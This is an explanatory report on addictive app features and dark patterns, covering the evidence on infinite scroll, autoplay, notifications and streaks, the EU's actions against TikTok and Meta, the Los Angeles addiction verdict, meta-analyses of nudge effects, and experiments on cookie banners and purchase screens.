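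In January 2026 X published code for its "For You" feed. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches for posts by others that match the user's history. A model based on the same design as X's chatbot, Grok, then uses the user's sequence of recent actions to predict about fifteen actions the user might take on each post. These include liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and following its author. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. The final score is again a weighted sum of the predictions, reduced if the post's author has already appeared in the feed.

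X says it has removed nearly all the rules engineers wrote about which facts about a post mattered, and left the model to learn what is relevant from users' behaviour. It did not publish the weights it gives to different user actions. In the weights Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and a report of abuse cancelled out more than 700 likes. Without the current weights, outsiders can see which actions X counts but can't work out whether a minute spent lingering on a post outweighs a small risk of annoying someone. Even with the weights, they couldn't tell whether users prefer the result, which researchers had to test separately in an audit of Twitter's older ranking.

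### What the evidence on features has to show

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reviewed the features around the feed in *Addictive online design* (November 2026). The review describes this kind of design as aimed at captivating attention and maximising engagement. It covers the business model behind the design, the common features, the psychology that makes them effective, the possible harms and the evidence on policy measures. It is more cautious about harm than about attention. It refers to the mechanisms that "underpin" the features' effectiveness, but says that problematic use "might result" and calls the risks to well-being "potential". It also identifies gaps in the evidence and points that researchers still dispute.

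The case against a feature requires showing that it increases use, that the extra use is unwanted or hard to control, and that the extra use does some harm. An A/B test can settle the first point within weeks, and platforms have run many such tests but published few of them. The other two points require evidence about the person rather than the app.

Much of the public dispute concerns the second step. Patrick Grady, head of European technology policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to the Commission's approach in a statement (ITIF, 2026). He cites the EU's own research that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and says no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction. He argues that if "addictive" merely means leading to excessive use, books and television might qualify. He is right about diagnosis,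 since the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder but has no equivalent for social media. The features may still be harmful, because people can lose sleep to something they wish they used less without having a disorder.

In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, Facebook researchers Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019) tried to measure this kind of use by surveying 20,000 American users and combining their answers with records of what they did on the site. They estimated that 3.1% felt they had lost control and had serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook. The Wall Street Journal later reported an internal estimate of about one user in eight, based on a looser definition. Those with problems spent more time on Facebook, particularly at night, but a smaller share of it browsing the feed and a larger share looking at people's profiles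 and sending messages. Some had recently gone through a break-up. These findings fit the criticism that regulators concentrate on scrolling and autoplay and neglect loneliness and distress. Because the study was a survey, it cannot show whether Facebook caused the problems or attracted people who already had them.

Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra (2025), in *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction*, studied how people in Germany perceive recommendations, autoplay, infinite scrolling and notifications. Their work helps show whether people want these features, but it can't show how much time the same people would have spent without them.

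Testing features separately may also understate their combined effect. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* argues that addictive design is a property of the whole service, in which the interface, the user's data and the ranking algorithm work together. An endless feed, for example, would not hold people's attention for long if the posts were dull. If a company removes one feature, the others may make up for much of the loss, so experiments may find a small effect for each feature even if removing all of them would have a large one.

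### Infinite scroll

As a user nears the last loaded post, the app fetches more, so she can keep scrolling without having to decide whether to open another page. She sees more posts per visit, which gives the company more places to put ads and more behaviour to train its model on.

Outsiders can check little causal evidence on infinite scroll. Campaigners often cite a 2005 experiment by Brian Wansink and colleagues, in which people whose soup bowls secretly refilled ate 73% more than people with ordinary bowls. Cornell University later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research, including misreporting data. Even if the result is correct, it is weak evidence about social media, because diners judge how much they have eaten by the level in the bowl, whereas people scrolling have a clock at the top of the screen. Infinite scroll very likely does increase use, since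 companies test such changes and have kept this one for years. It remains unclear how large the increase is and how much of it people would rather do without.

### Autoplay

When a video ends, the next one starts within seconds unless the viewer stops it. Because continuing requires no action, the company gains viewing time it might not otherwise have had.

*An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 76 Netflix users in the United States. Turning autoplay off significantly reduced how much they watched each day and how long their sessions lasted. The sample was small, and participants knew that autoplay was off, which may have made them more conscious of their viewing. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's benefits outweighed its effects on them.

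Suppose that 60 of every 100 viewers go on to another episode with autoplay, but only 45 do when they have to press a button. The extra 15 watch for forty more minutes because autoplay saves them about a second of effort. They can't have cared much about either watching the next episode or stopping, since they could have done either with about a second's effort. The case for revealed preference is weakest here, because a choice that changes with so little effort is almost no evidence of what the person wants.

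### Notifications

An app may notify a user because another person did something, such as sending a message, or because the user has been away for three days. A user who opens the app in response often stays for something else. The company gains an active day and possibly a longer session.

There is strong evidence that notifications affect use, because the large platforms have randomised them and reported some of the results, as Pinterest did for its badge and Facebook for its year-long experiment. Those results don't show how notifications affect the users themselves. Fitz and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone's alerts in different ways for two weeks. Those who got them in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and more in control than those who got them as usual. People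 who received none saw few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing something. People seem to value being told things, and the harm seems to come mostly from the timing and number of interruptions. For example, when a messaging app alerts a parent to a cancelled school bus, the alert both raises the app's engagement and helps the parent.

### Variable rewards

Each time someone refreshes a feed or checks how a post is doing, the result might be disappointing or enjoyable. In Euronews (2026), Natasha Schüll, a New York University researcher who has studied gambling, compares this to a slot machine because both give unpredictable rewards and quick feedback. In the same article, Christian Montag, who studies the brain and behaviour at the University of Macau, says that people enjoy getting a like and post again to repeat the feeling, which can become a habit. The company benefits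 because people check more often and post more material for other people's feeds.

The theory comes from laboratory work on animals. In the 1950s the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked fast and steadily when food came after an unpredictable number of pecks, and kept going long after the food stopped. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) looked for similar learning in people. It analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and found that the timing of posts fitted a model in which people post sooner when they have been getting more likes. In a separate experiment with 176 participants, changing the number of likes changed how quickly people posted.

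This is good evidence that people respond to rewards, but it doesn't show that the unpredictability of the rewards keeps them there, as the comparison with slot machines implies. To test that, a platform would have to give two groups the same average number of likes or good posts, delivered evenly to one and erratically to the other. Also, a casino sets the odds of a payout, whereas likes vary mostly because friends are busy or a joke falls flat. Good ranking should even make a feed more predictable, by putting the best posts near the top. Of the five features discussed here, this one has perhaps the weakest direct evidence, although the psychological theory behind it is the most elaborate.

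### Duolingo's streak

When a day is nearly over and a Duolingo user has not done a lesson, the approaching deadline, usually accompanied by a reminder, prompts them to do at least one to keep their streak. Duolingo gains an active day and a higher rate of current-user retention, which it had identified through its growth model as the most important rate. The streak becomes harder to abandon as it grows, because a learner on day 300 has more to lose than one on day 3.

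There is reasonable evidence that streaks change behaviour. In a series of experiments in *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023), people who had done the same things saw a record that highlighted either an intact streak or a broken one. Those who saw the broken streak were less likely to continue, so a streak can also drive people away after one missed day. A larger test came in 2016, when GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, removed streak counters from users' profiles without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2021) found that programmers then abandoned long runs of daily activity and worked less at weekends. Days with a single contribution also became less common, which suggests that programmers had made some of those contributions only to keep the counter going.

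A similar thing could easily happen on Duolingo. A learner who would study for ten minutes on five days a week without the streak might add a two-minute lesson on each of the other two days to maintain it. Her active days would rise by 40%, but her study time by only 8%. Another learner, who would have given up in March, might keep going until December because of her streak. She might gain a great deal, but Duolingo's data would show both learners as people who came back.

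The streak is a harder case than autoplay because many people want the pressure. Someone who knows she tends to put off studying may welcome a penalty for skipping a day. Economists call this kind of self-imposed constraint a commitment device, and some studies of these devices measure outcomes. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes a Philippine bank that offered customers an account they could not withdraw from until a date or amount they had chosen. About 28% accepted. Losing access to the money was unpleasant, but it was the reason the account worked. After a year, the savings of everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of the control group.

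Those savers chose the account and its terms in advance, whereas Duolingo gives every learner a streak and decides what breaks it. But Duolingo has made the streak more forgiving. Learners can use a "streak freeze" to cover a missed day, and Duolingo reports that letting them hold two instead of one raised the number of daily learners by 0.38%. This may suggest that the streak doesn't work only by trapping people, because then making it easier to miss a day should probably have reduced use. The increase is also consistent with longer streaks being stronger traps, since a freeze saves a streak that would otherwise have ended and released the learner.

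A better test would randomly assign learners to see a streak or not, then give both groups a language test after six months, including those who had quit. The company could also ask learners in the morning, when no streak is at risk, whether they want the counter for the next month. A learner who keeps choosing the counter and learns more because of it benefits from the pressure. One who would switch it off but cannot bring herself to at midnight is in the position that critics describe. The number of learners of each kind matters more for judging the feature than its total effect on retention.

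### European findings against TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to users' well-being, and to take reasonable measures against them. The European Commission, which enforces the act for these platforms, can take action if a company failed to examine a serious risk properly or did too little about it, without having to prove that a feature made a particular person ill.

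On 6 February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok, objecting to its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (Tamsut, 2026, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*). The Commission argued that constant new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". According to Negreiro and Anaç, it also found that TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night. Night-time use is better evidence of compulsive use than total time because it usually cuts into sleep, and it matches what Facebook's own researchers found among people who reported problems.

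TikTok already had screen-time tools and parental controls, but the Commission considered them ineffective because users can dismiss the reminders and parents do not step in, TechCentral.ie reports. It suggested that TikTok disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce screen-time breaks and change its recommendations. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in 2025. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them.

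On 10 July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. It cited infinite scroll and autoplay, among other features (Hutchinson, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*, 2026). Meta must change key features or risk a fine that could run into billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). Six per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion.

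In November the Commission added a second preliminary finding against TikTok, about what the feed shows people rather than how it keeps them scrolling. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) explains that the Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which young or vulnerable people repeatedly see material that can harm their mental health. Dittmer works for Amnesty International, whose studies found that the feed could lead children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. A ranking formula can do this without anyone intending it, because if distressed teenagers linger on sad videos, a feed ranked by predicted viewing time will show them more.

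All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the Commission's evidence, reply to it and offer changes before the Commission decides whether they have broken the law.

### Proposals to regulate the features directly

The Commission also wants rules that apply to the features themselves. In autumn 2026 it proposed the KIDS Act, on children's safety online, and the Digital Fairness Act, a wider reform of consumer law. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that would bind companies. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply only 12 months after coming into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital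 Fairness Act* (2026).

EU consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", a term that suggests purchases. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that one clause of the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is also such a decision. A regulator could then treat a design that distorts someone's choice to keep scrolling much as it treats one that distorts a purchase.

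According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal would also let people turn off addictive features. This would help those who know they want to stop, and it would produce useful evidence, because turning off autoplay indicates what a user prefers on reflection. But few people change settings, and the Commission itself criticised TikTok for relying on tools that users ignore, so the option would protect people far better if the features were off by default. Writing on behalf of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes a related complaint in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

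Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's estimate that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Pricing lost time requires deciding which hours people lost and which they enjoyed, which can't be determined from usage data alone. Counting a fifth of the hours on an app as unwanted, rather than a tenth, would double the estimate for that app.

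### The Los Angeles trial

US federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a young woman who says she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, therefore sued over the products' design rather than their content. Her case was a bellwether, a trial that courts and lawyers use to judge how a large group of similar claims might turn out. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial began.

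Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, relied heavily on internal documents. Besides the milestones for daily Instagram use, he showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out aims to increase time spent by more than 10%, Reuters reported. Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising time. He testified at trial that the company once had such goals but had since changed its approach. Jurors also saw a message in which a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug.

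The emails are strong evidence that Meta tried to increase time spent, but they do little to establish whether the extra time was bad for people. A company that believed people spend more time on things they value would have set the same goals. A jury would learn more about harm from internal research on people who wanted to cut down and could not than from a target for time spent.

The companies' defence focused on the causes of the plaintiff's difficulties, which Meta attributed to troubles in her life outside social media. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, accepted that "problematic use" exists but distinguished it from clinical addiction. Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform rather than a social network. Outside causes are hard to rule out for any one person, because nobody can observe how that person would have grown up without the apps. But under California law, a jury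 can find a company liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if other things contributed.

The jury found Meta and YouTube liable on 25 March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026). The damages were $6 million, about 15 minutes of Meta's revenue, so the verdict matters mainly for the claims still to come. A Los Angeles judge has refused to overturn it, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, disputing the jury's conclusion that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*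 (2026).

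## Nudges and dark patterns: where researchers draw the line

The Los Angeles jury had to judge only two companies' designs. Researchers have looked for a general rule that separates acceptable steering from unacceptable steering, but haven't agreed on one.

### Nudge, sludge and dark pattern

Anyone who designs a form, a canteen or an app has to put the options in some order and decide what happens to people who choose nothing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this arrangement choice architecture. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they recommended changing it to steer people towards better decisions while leaving every option open and its price about the same. For example, a canteen can nudge people by moving fruit to eye level, but not by banning cake.

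Thaler later popularised the term "sludge" for friction that wastes people's time or money, or keeps them from something they want. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) gives the example of the lingerie company Savage X Fenty, whose customers could join a membership scheme online but had to phone to cancel.

Harry Brignull, a British interface designer, coined "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". His original list had a dozen types, and other researchers soon added their own lists and definitions. Mathur and colleagues compared 19 definitions and found that ten did not mention whether anyone gains or loses from the design. Some definitions did not fit the examples given with them. Brignull's list includes "confirmshaming", in which the button for declining an offer is labelled something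 like "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price". It is hard to see how this counts as a trick, because it is unpleasant but hides nothing.

### What the designer changes

Mathur and colleagues describe six attributes that dark patterns can have, rather than proposing another definition. The first four in the table change the options people have, and the last two change the information they receive.

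| Attribute | What the designer does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric | Makes one option harder to choose than another | One click accepts tracking, but refusing it takes seven screens |
| Restrictive | Removes an option that people should have | Nobody can open an account without accepting marketing emails |
| Unequal treatment | Gives some users worse options than others | Players who pay can skip a level that everyone else must finish |
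| Covert | Hides the way the options influence the choice | A deliberately poor third plan makes the expensive plan look reasonable |
| Deceptive | Creates a false belief | A countdown timer starts again when it reaches zero |
| Information-hiding | Leaves out or delays a fact that people need | A fee first appears on the payment page |

The distinction between options and information matters because the remedies differ. A company can fix a hidden fee by showing it earlier, but telling customers that they must phone to cancel leaves cancelling just as slow.

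The attributes describe how a design works but don't determine whether it is wrong. Autoplay is asymmetric because a viewer has to act to stop but not to continue. The same is true of almost any default, including ones most people welcome.

### Sixty-four types at three levels

Regulators added to the confusion by inventing new names for patterns that academics had already described. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) combined ten taxonomies, half of them from regulators and other public bodies. These contained 245 entries, which grew to 262 after two of the sources were revised. Merging the duplicates left 64 types according to the abstract, or 65 according to the main text, arranged at three levels.

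The high-level patterns are general strategies, such as obstruction, which means making a task harder than it needs to be. One mid-level pattern under obstruction is the "roach motel", in which a user expects an action to be as easy to reverse as it was to take and finds that it isn't. The low-level patterns are specific forms that an inspector or a program could look for on a screen. One form of roach motel is the "immortal account", such as a fitness app that lets someone join in a minute but gives them no way to delete their account. A legislator could ban obstruction in general terms, and a regulator could enforce the ban by checking for a working delete button.

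Autoplay is harder to classify. Gray and colleagues place it under "attention capture", a form of "forced action", which requires people to do something extra before they can continue, but autoplay requires nothing of the viewer. They also write in their definition that viewers may watch more than they intended, which an outsider would have to establish. The participants in the Netflix experiment disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having, and listing it as a dark pattern does not settle that question.

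Much of the research only identifies and labels dark patterns. *Mapping the Landscape of Dark Patterns Scholarship* (Gray, Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 empirical papers. In 36 of them, researchers inspected interfaces and recorded what they found. Only 14 included experiments on how designs affect users, and half of those concerned consent banners.

### One default, two cases

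A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Suppose an employer pays 5% of each new worker's wages into a pension unless the worker opts out. 90% of workers stay in, though only 60% would have signed up unprompted. Suppose also that a shopping app's sign-up page has a pre-ticked box that lets the company share purchase records with advertisers. 90% of users leave it ticked, though only 20% would have ticked it themselves.

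Both designs depend on inertia and let people refuse. Yet automatic pension enrolment is a standard example of a good nudge, while Gray and colleagues would class the box as a "bad default". Four tests might explain the difference: the designer's intent, the user's later judgement, how easily the user can reverse the choice, and whether the design does harm.

The tests give the same result for the worst conduct. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) describes how TurboTax, an American tax program, hid the free version that the government required it to offer people on low incomes, so that they would use the paid one. It is difficult to find a test that would excuse this, but ordinary defaults are harder to classify.

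Intent does not cleanly separate the two cases, because motives are often mixed. The employer wants its workers to have an income in old age, but the firm that runs the pension also earns fees from every worker who stays in. Although the app's owner wants advertising revenue, its manager may sincerely believe that people prefer relevant ads.

Outsiders also cannot observe a designer's intent. *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns* (Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää) examined four of the most cited papers on the subject. All four described designers as acting with malicious intent, and none tested whether they did. Designers may instead be following a manager's orders, copying a trend, trying to help, or failing to foresee how people will read the page. A/B testing makes intent even harder to identify. A team that tries twenty sign-up pages and keeps the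 one with the most consents may end up with a misleading page without anyone intending to mislead.

A company's records can provide strong evidence of intent, though, if they show that it tested a clearer page and dropped it because fewer people agreed. An investigator who can demand the records may find this out, but a user or an academic usually can't. California's privacy law avoids the problem because it defines dark patterns by their effect, regardless of the business's intent.

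Thaler and Sunstein's own standard is that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. One way to apply it is to ask the workers and the app's users a year later whether they are glad of the outcome. The standard has some experimental support. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's response to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether they had been told about the nudge. That suggests many nudges help people do what they already meant to do.

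However, the answer may depend on when someone asks. A worker may resent the smaller pay packet at 30 but be grateful for the pension at 70. People also get used to what they have, so a default can create the approval that later seems to justify it. Many of the app's users will never learn where their data went, so they won't be able to judge it later. Even if 80 of the 90 workers who stay enrolled are glad, the other ten may have good reasons not to be.

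Judged by ease of reversal, the pension is, surprisingly, a worse design than the ticked box. Unticking the box takes a second, whereas leaving the pension requires a form, and many schemes lock away the money already paid in until retirement. The result changes if reversal means undoing the consequences, because the app's owner can't retrieve data that advertisers have copied.

The test works better when a company has made one choice much harder than the other, as when refusing tracking takes seven screens and accepting it takes one click. Even then, friction sometimes protects people. Gray and colleagues suggest listing delayed account deletion as a kind of roach motel, but a week's delay would also help someone who deleted ten years of photographs in anger.

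Harm is difficult to judge because it varies between people and may not fall on the user. A worker with credit-card debt at 25% interest would probably do better to pay that off before saving for retirement, so even a good default, such as automatic enrolment in a retirement plan, costs this person money. A pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing may do no noticeable harm to anyone who leaves it ticked, and some users may see more useful ads. The damage may come later and affect others, as when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on Facebook users for use in election campaigns.

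A lie that turns out well can also pass a harm test. Suppose a fake countdown timer hurries someone into buying a coat that she comes to love. The timer would fail a test based on autonomy, meaning people's ability to act on their own reasons. But Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that designs that change people's decisions for their own good would fail it too, and the pension default could easily be one of them.

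In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that consent by pre-ticked box violates European data protection law. The ruling suggests a narrower way to distinguish the employer's default from the app's, based on whether inaction is treated as a choice. An employer can enrol its workers without claiming that they asked for it. The app's owner, however, treats an untouched box as the user's agreement, although 70 of the 90 people who left it ticked would not have ticked it themselves. A video service makes the same mistake if it counts every autoplayed episode as something the viewer chose. This distinction only rules out treating inaction as a choice, so it cannot show whether autoplay is good for viewers.

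### How much nudges change behaviour

Where to draw the line matters partly because these designs can change what people do. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022) and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the data are bell-shaped, an effect of 0.43 means the average person in the nudged group scores higher than about 67% of the control group.

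Mertens and colleagues also reported "moderate" publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and of researchers to leave failures unpublished. Suppose 100 teams test a nudge that does nothing. Two or three will get a significant positive result by chance, and if only those teams publish, the nudge will appear to work in every published study.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) called the publication bias severe in their reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Correcting for it reduced the average effect to 0.04, and to zero for nudges that only supply information. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected effect was 0.12, with a range of uncertainty from 0 to 0.43.

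The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than its results. In their main analysis, the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges have an average effect. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the data were about three times as likely if there is an effect, which they call weak evidence for one. They also found large differences between studies and accept that some nudges may work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08, but they were less pessimistic about defaults.

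These corrections depend on assumptions too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the results Mertens and colleagues collected were positive. The average near zero comes from models in which true effects follow a bell curve, so almost as many nudges backfire as succeed. Few failures appear in print, so under these models many must have gone unpublished. But the published results also fit another explanation, in which nudges rarely backfire, most do very little and a few do a lot. Among the positive effects alone, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37. That figure is too optimistic for anyone planning a new nudge, since they can't know beforehand that the effect will be positive.

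According to the same reanalysis, the largest effect in the collection, *d* = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days and found that customers ate more. It is doubtful that this counts as a nudge. The statistics bloggers Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that averages of this kind are often meaningless because they include invalid tests and combine results that are not comparable.

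To include the failed trials missing from the published literature, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that run trials for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports their figures. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, from about 26% to 35%. In the units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, the increase was 1.4 points, from about 17.5% to 19%. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication and small samples in the academic work. The smaller effect was still highly significant, and would mean 14,000 more people in every million doing what the designers wanted.

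Conti and colleagues describe a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to almost zero after correction for small studies' tendency to report larger effects. Such corrections can be too strong, and most of the underlying reviews were of low quality. Nudges that change the structure of a decision had the largest average effect, at 0.40, though the difference from other kinds was not statistically reliable.

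The average nudge is a poor guide to the nudges in a successful app. A government planning a single letter needs to know what a typical nudge does, but a software company can try thousands of changes on millions of people and keep the few that work. It can also detect effects that a typical academic experiment would miss, such as the small effect of Duolingo's second streak freeze.

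## What interface design does to consent, purchases and cancellation

Cookie banners are a good place to measure how the design of a single screen affects people's choices. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use some of them to recognise the same person on different sites. European law requires a site to ask before storing any cookie it doesn't strictly need. People therefore answer much the same question on many sites, and researchers can change how a site asks it without changing anything else.

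### Cookie banners

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the consent notice on a German shopping site for four months and recorded what 82,890 ordinary visitors did. In the first experiment, people responded most often when the notice was at the bottom left of the screen and least often when it was a bar across the top. In the second, with 36,530 visitors, more people accepted when the design favoured acceptance, for example by highlighting one button or ticking boxes in advance. More people also accepted when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. When the boxes started unticked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for every purpose.

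That last figure may leave out visitors who didn't mind cookies, because allowing everything meant noticing the banner, bothering with it and ticking every box, for no obvious gain. Acceptance can be just as misleading. In a follow-up survey of a little over 100 visitors, a common reason for accepting was the belief that the site would not work otherwise.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people a browser extension that displayed consent notices in eight designs as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen, as many sites had done, so that people had to open another screen to refuse, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed options on the first screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the page made no difference. The sample was small, though each person answered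 many notices.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) used a similar extension to show each person a randomly chosen cookie banner on each site, so the same person saw several designs, both during set tasks and during ordinary browsing. When the design did not push them either way, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Moving an option behind an extra click led many people to choose one that was still in view. Many others closed the banner without choosing anything.

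With no obvious trick on the screen, fewer than one in a thousand people accepted all cookies in the German experiment, compared with more than half in this one. Differences in the people, sites and years could explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from having to tick several boxes rather than press one button.

### Purchases

People lose nothing they can see by agreeing to cookies, so they may not think much about it. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested whether design matters as much when people believe they are spending money. They surveyed almost 2,000 American adults about privacy and, near the end, offered them a paid identity theft protection plan. The plan did not exist, and the researchers explained this afterwards. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator.

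| Version | How people could refuse | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Click "decline" | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | Open "other options", then choose a button saying they did not want to protect their data | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | Do the same, then wait through pages of information and answer a confusing final question | 42% | 37% |

The assignment was random, so the three groups would have accepted at about the same rate on the same screen. The aggressive version therefore produced roughly 31 more acceptances than the plain screen for every 100 people who finished the survey, or 26 more if the people who quit count as refusals. Nearly three quarters of the people who accepted the aggressive version would not have signed up from the plain screen.

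The price of the plan had no detectable effect on whether people who saw the dark patterns accepted it. This is strong evidence that they didn't accept because they thought the plan was worth the money, since a higher price should have put some of them off. The aggressive version also made people angry, but the mild version more than doubled sign-ups without doing so. This weakens the industry's argument that companies that harm users eventually lose them, because users have to notice the harm before they leave over it.

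In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse increased sign-ups the most. Telling people that they must act now did not increase sign-ups.

Those results make it harder to interpret counts of dark patterns on real sites. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues wrote a program that opened product pages, put items in the cart and went as far as the checkout, then searched the text it had collected. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of 11,286 shopping sites, or 11.1%. On 183 sites they found outright deception, such as a countdown timer that has no effect on the offer when it runs out. More than half of the 1,818 patterns were countdown timers or low-stock messages, and only nine were trick questions. Time and stock pressure of this sort did little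 in the experiment, though it might work better for shoes than for identity protection. But the program read only text and never bought anything, so it would have missed many of the stronger designs. The 11.1% is best read as a minimum for how common dark patterns were, and it doesn't measure how much harm they did.

### Can a screen be neutral?

If acceptance depends this much on the screen's design, the obvious remedy is a neutral screen. The best candidate has two buttons of the same size and colour, and either answer takes one click. This removes the largest distortion in these experiments, which came from making one answer take more work than the other.

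The designer still has to put one button first, but can balance the effect of order by swapping the buttons for half the users. Wording is harder to make neutral. In their third experiment, Utz and colleagues compared "this website uses cookies" with "this website collects your data". More people responded to the cookie version, but those who saw it were less likely to allow cookies. Both sentences are true, and it isn't clear which one a neutral screen should use.

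Every consent banner needs a default for people who close it without choosing. Farronato and colleagues used people's choices to estimate which design would leave consumers best off. The best banner had no dark patterns and treated inaction as acceptance. Letting people decide once, in their browser settings, would be even better, mainly because it would save time.

Acceptance can come out as the better default for visitors who close a consent banner without answering. Suppose that of 100 visitors, 33 click "accept", 27 click "reject" and 40 close the banner. If those 40 have the same tastes as the others, 22 of them would have accepted and 18 would have refused, so treating all 40 as accepting gives slightly more of them what they would have picked. But the 18 are tracked without having agreed. People who close banners may also differ from those who answer, and the estimate assumes that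 the people who clicked "accept" knew what they were agreeing to.

A more modest approach is to report a range instead of a single figure. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, 11% accepted on the plain screen, and 63% refused or quit even on the most aggressive one. The choice of the other 26% depended on the screen, assuming that nobody who would have accepted on the plain screen refused the aggressive one out of irritation. If that is roughly right, most people did not want the plan, a useful conclusion that doesn't require a neutral screen. For cookies, the range runs from almost nobody to more than half, which is too wide to show much about what the public wants. Many people may have no settled view about cookies that a better banner could reveal.

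### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a subscription that includes faster delivery and streaming video. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime's sign-up and cancellation processes. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the FTC alleged that Amazon made the price and automatic renewal hard to notice during sign-up, and that shoppers who wanted to decline had to press a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Shoppers without Prime could still get free delivery on larger orders.

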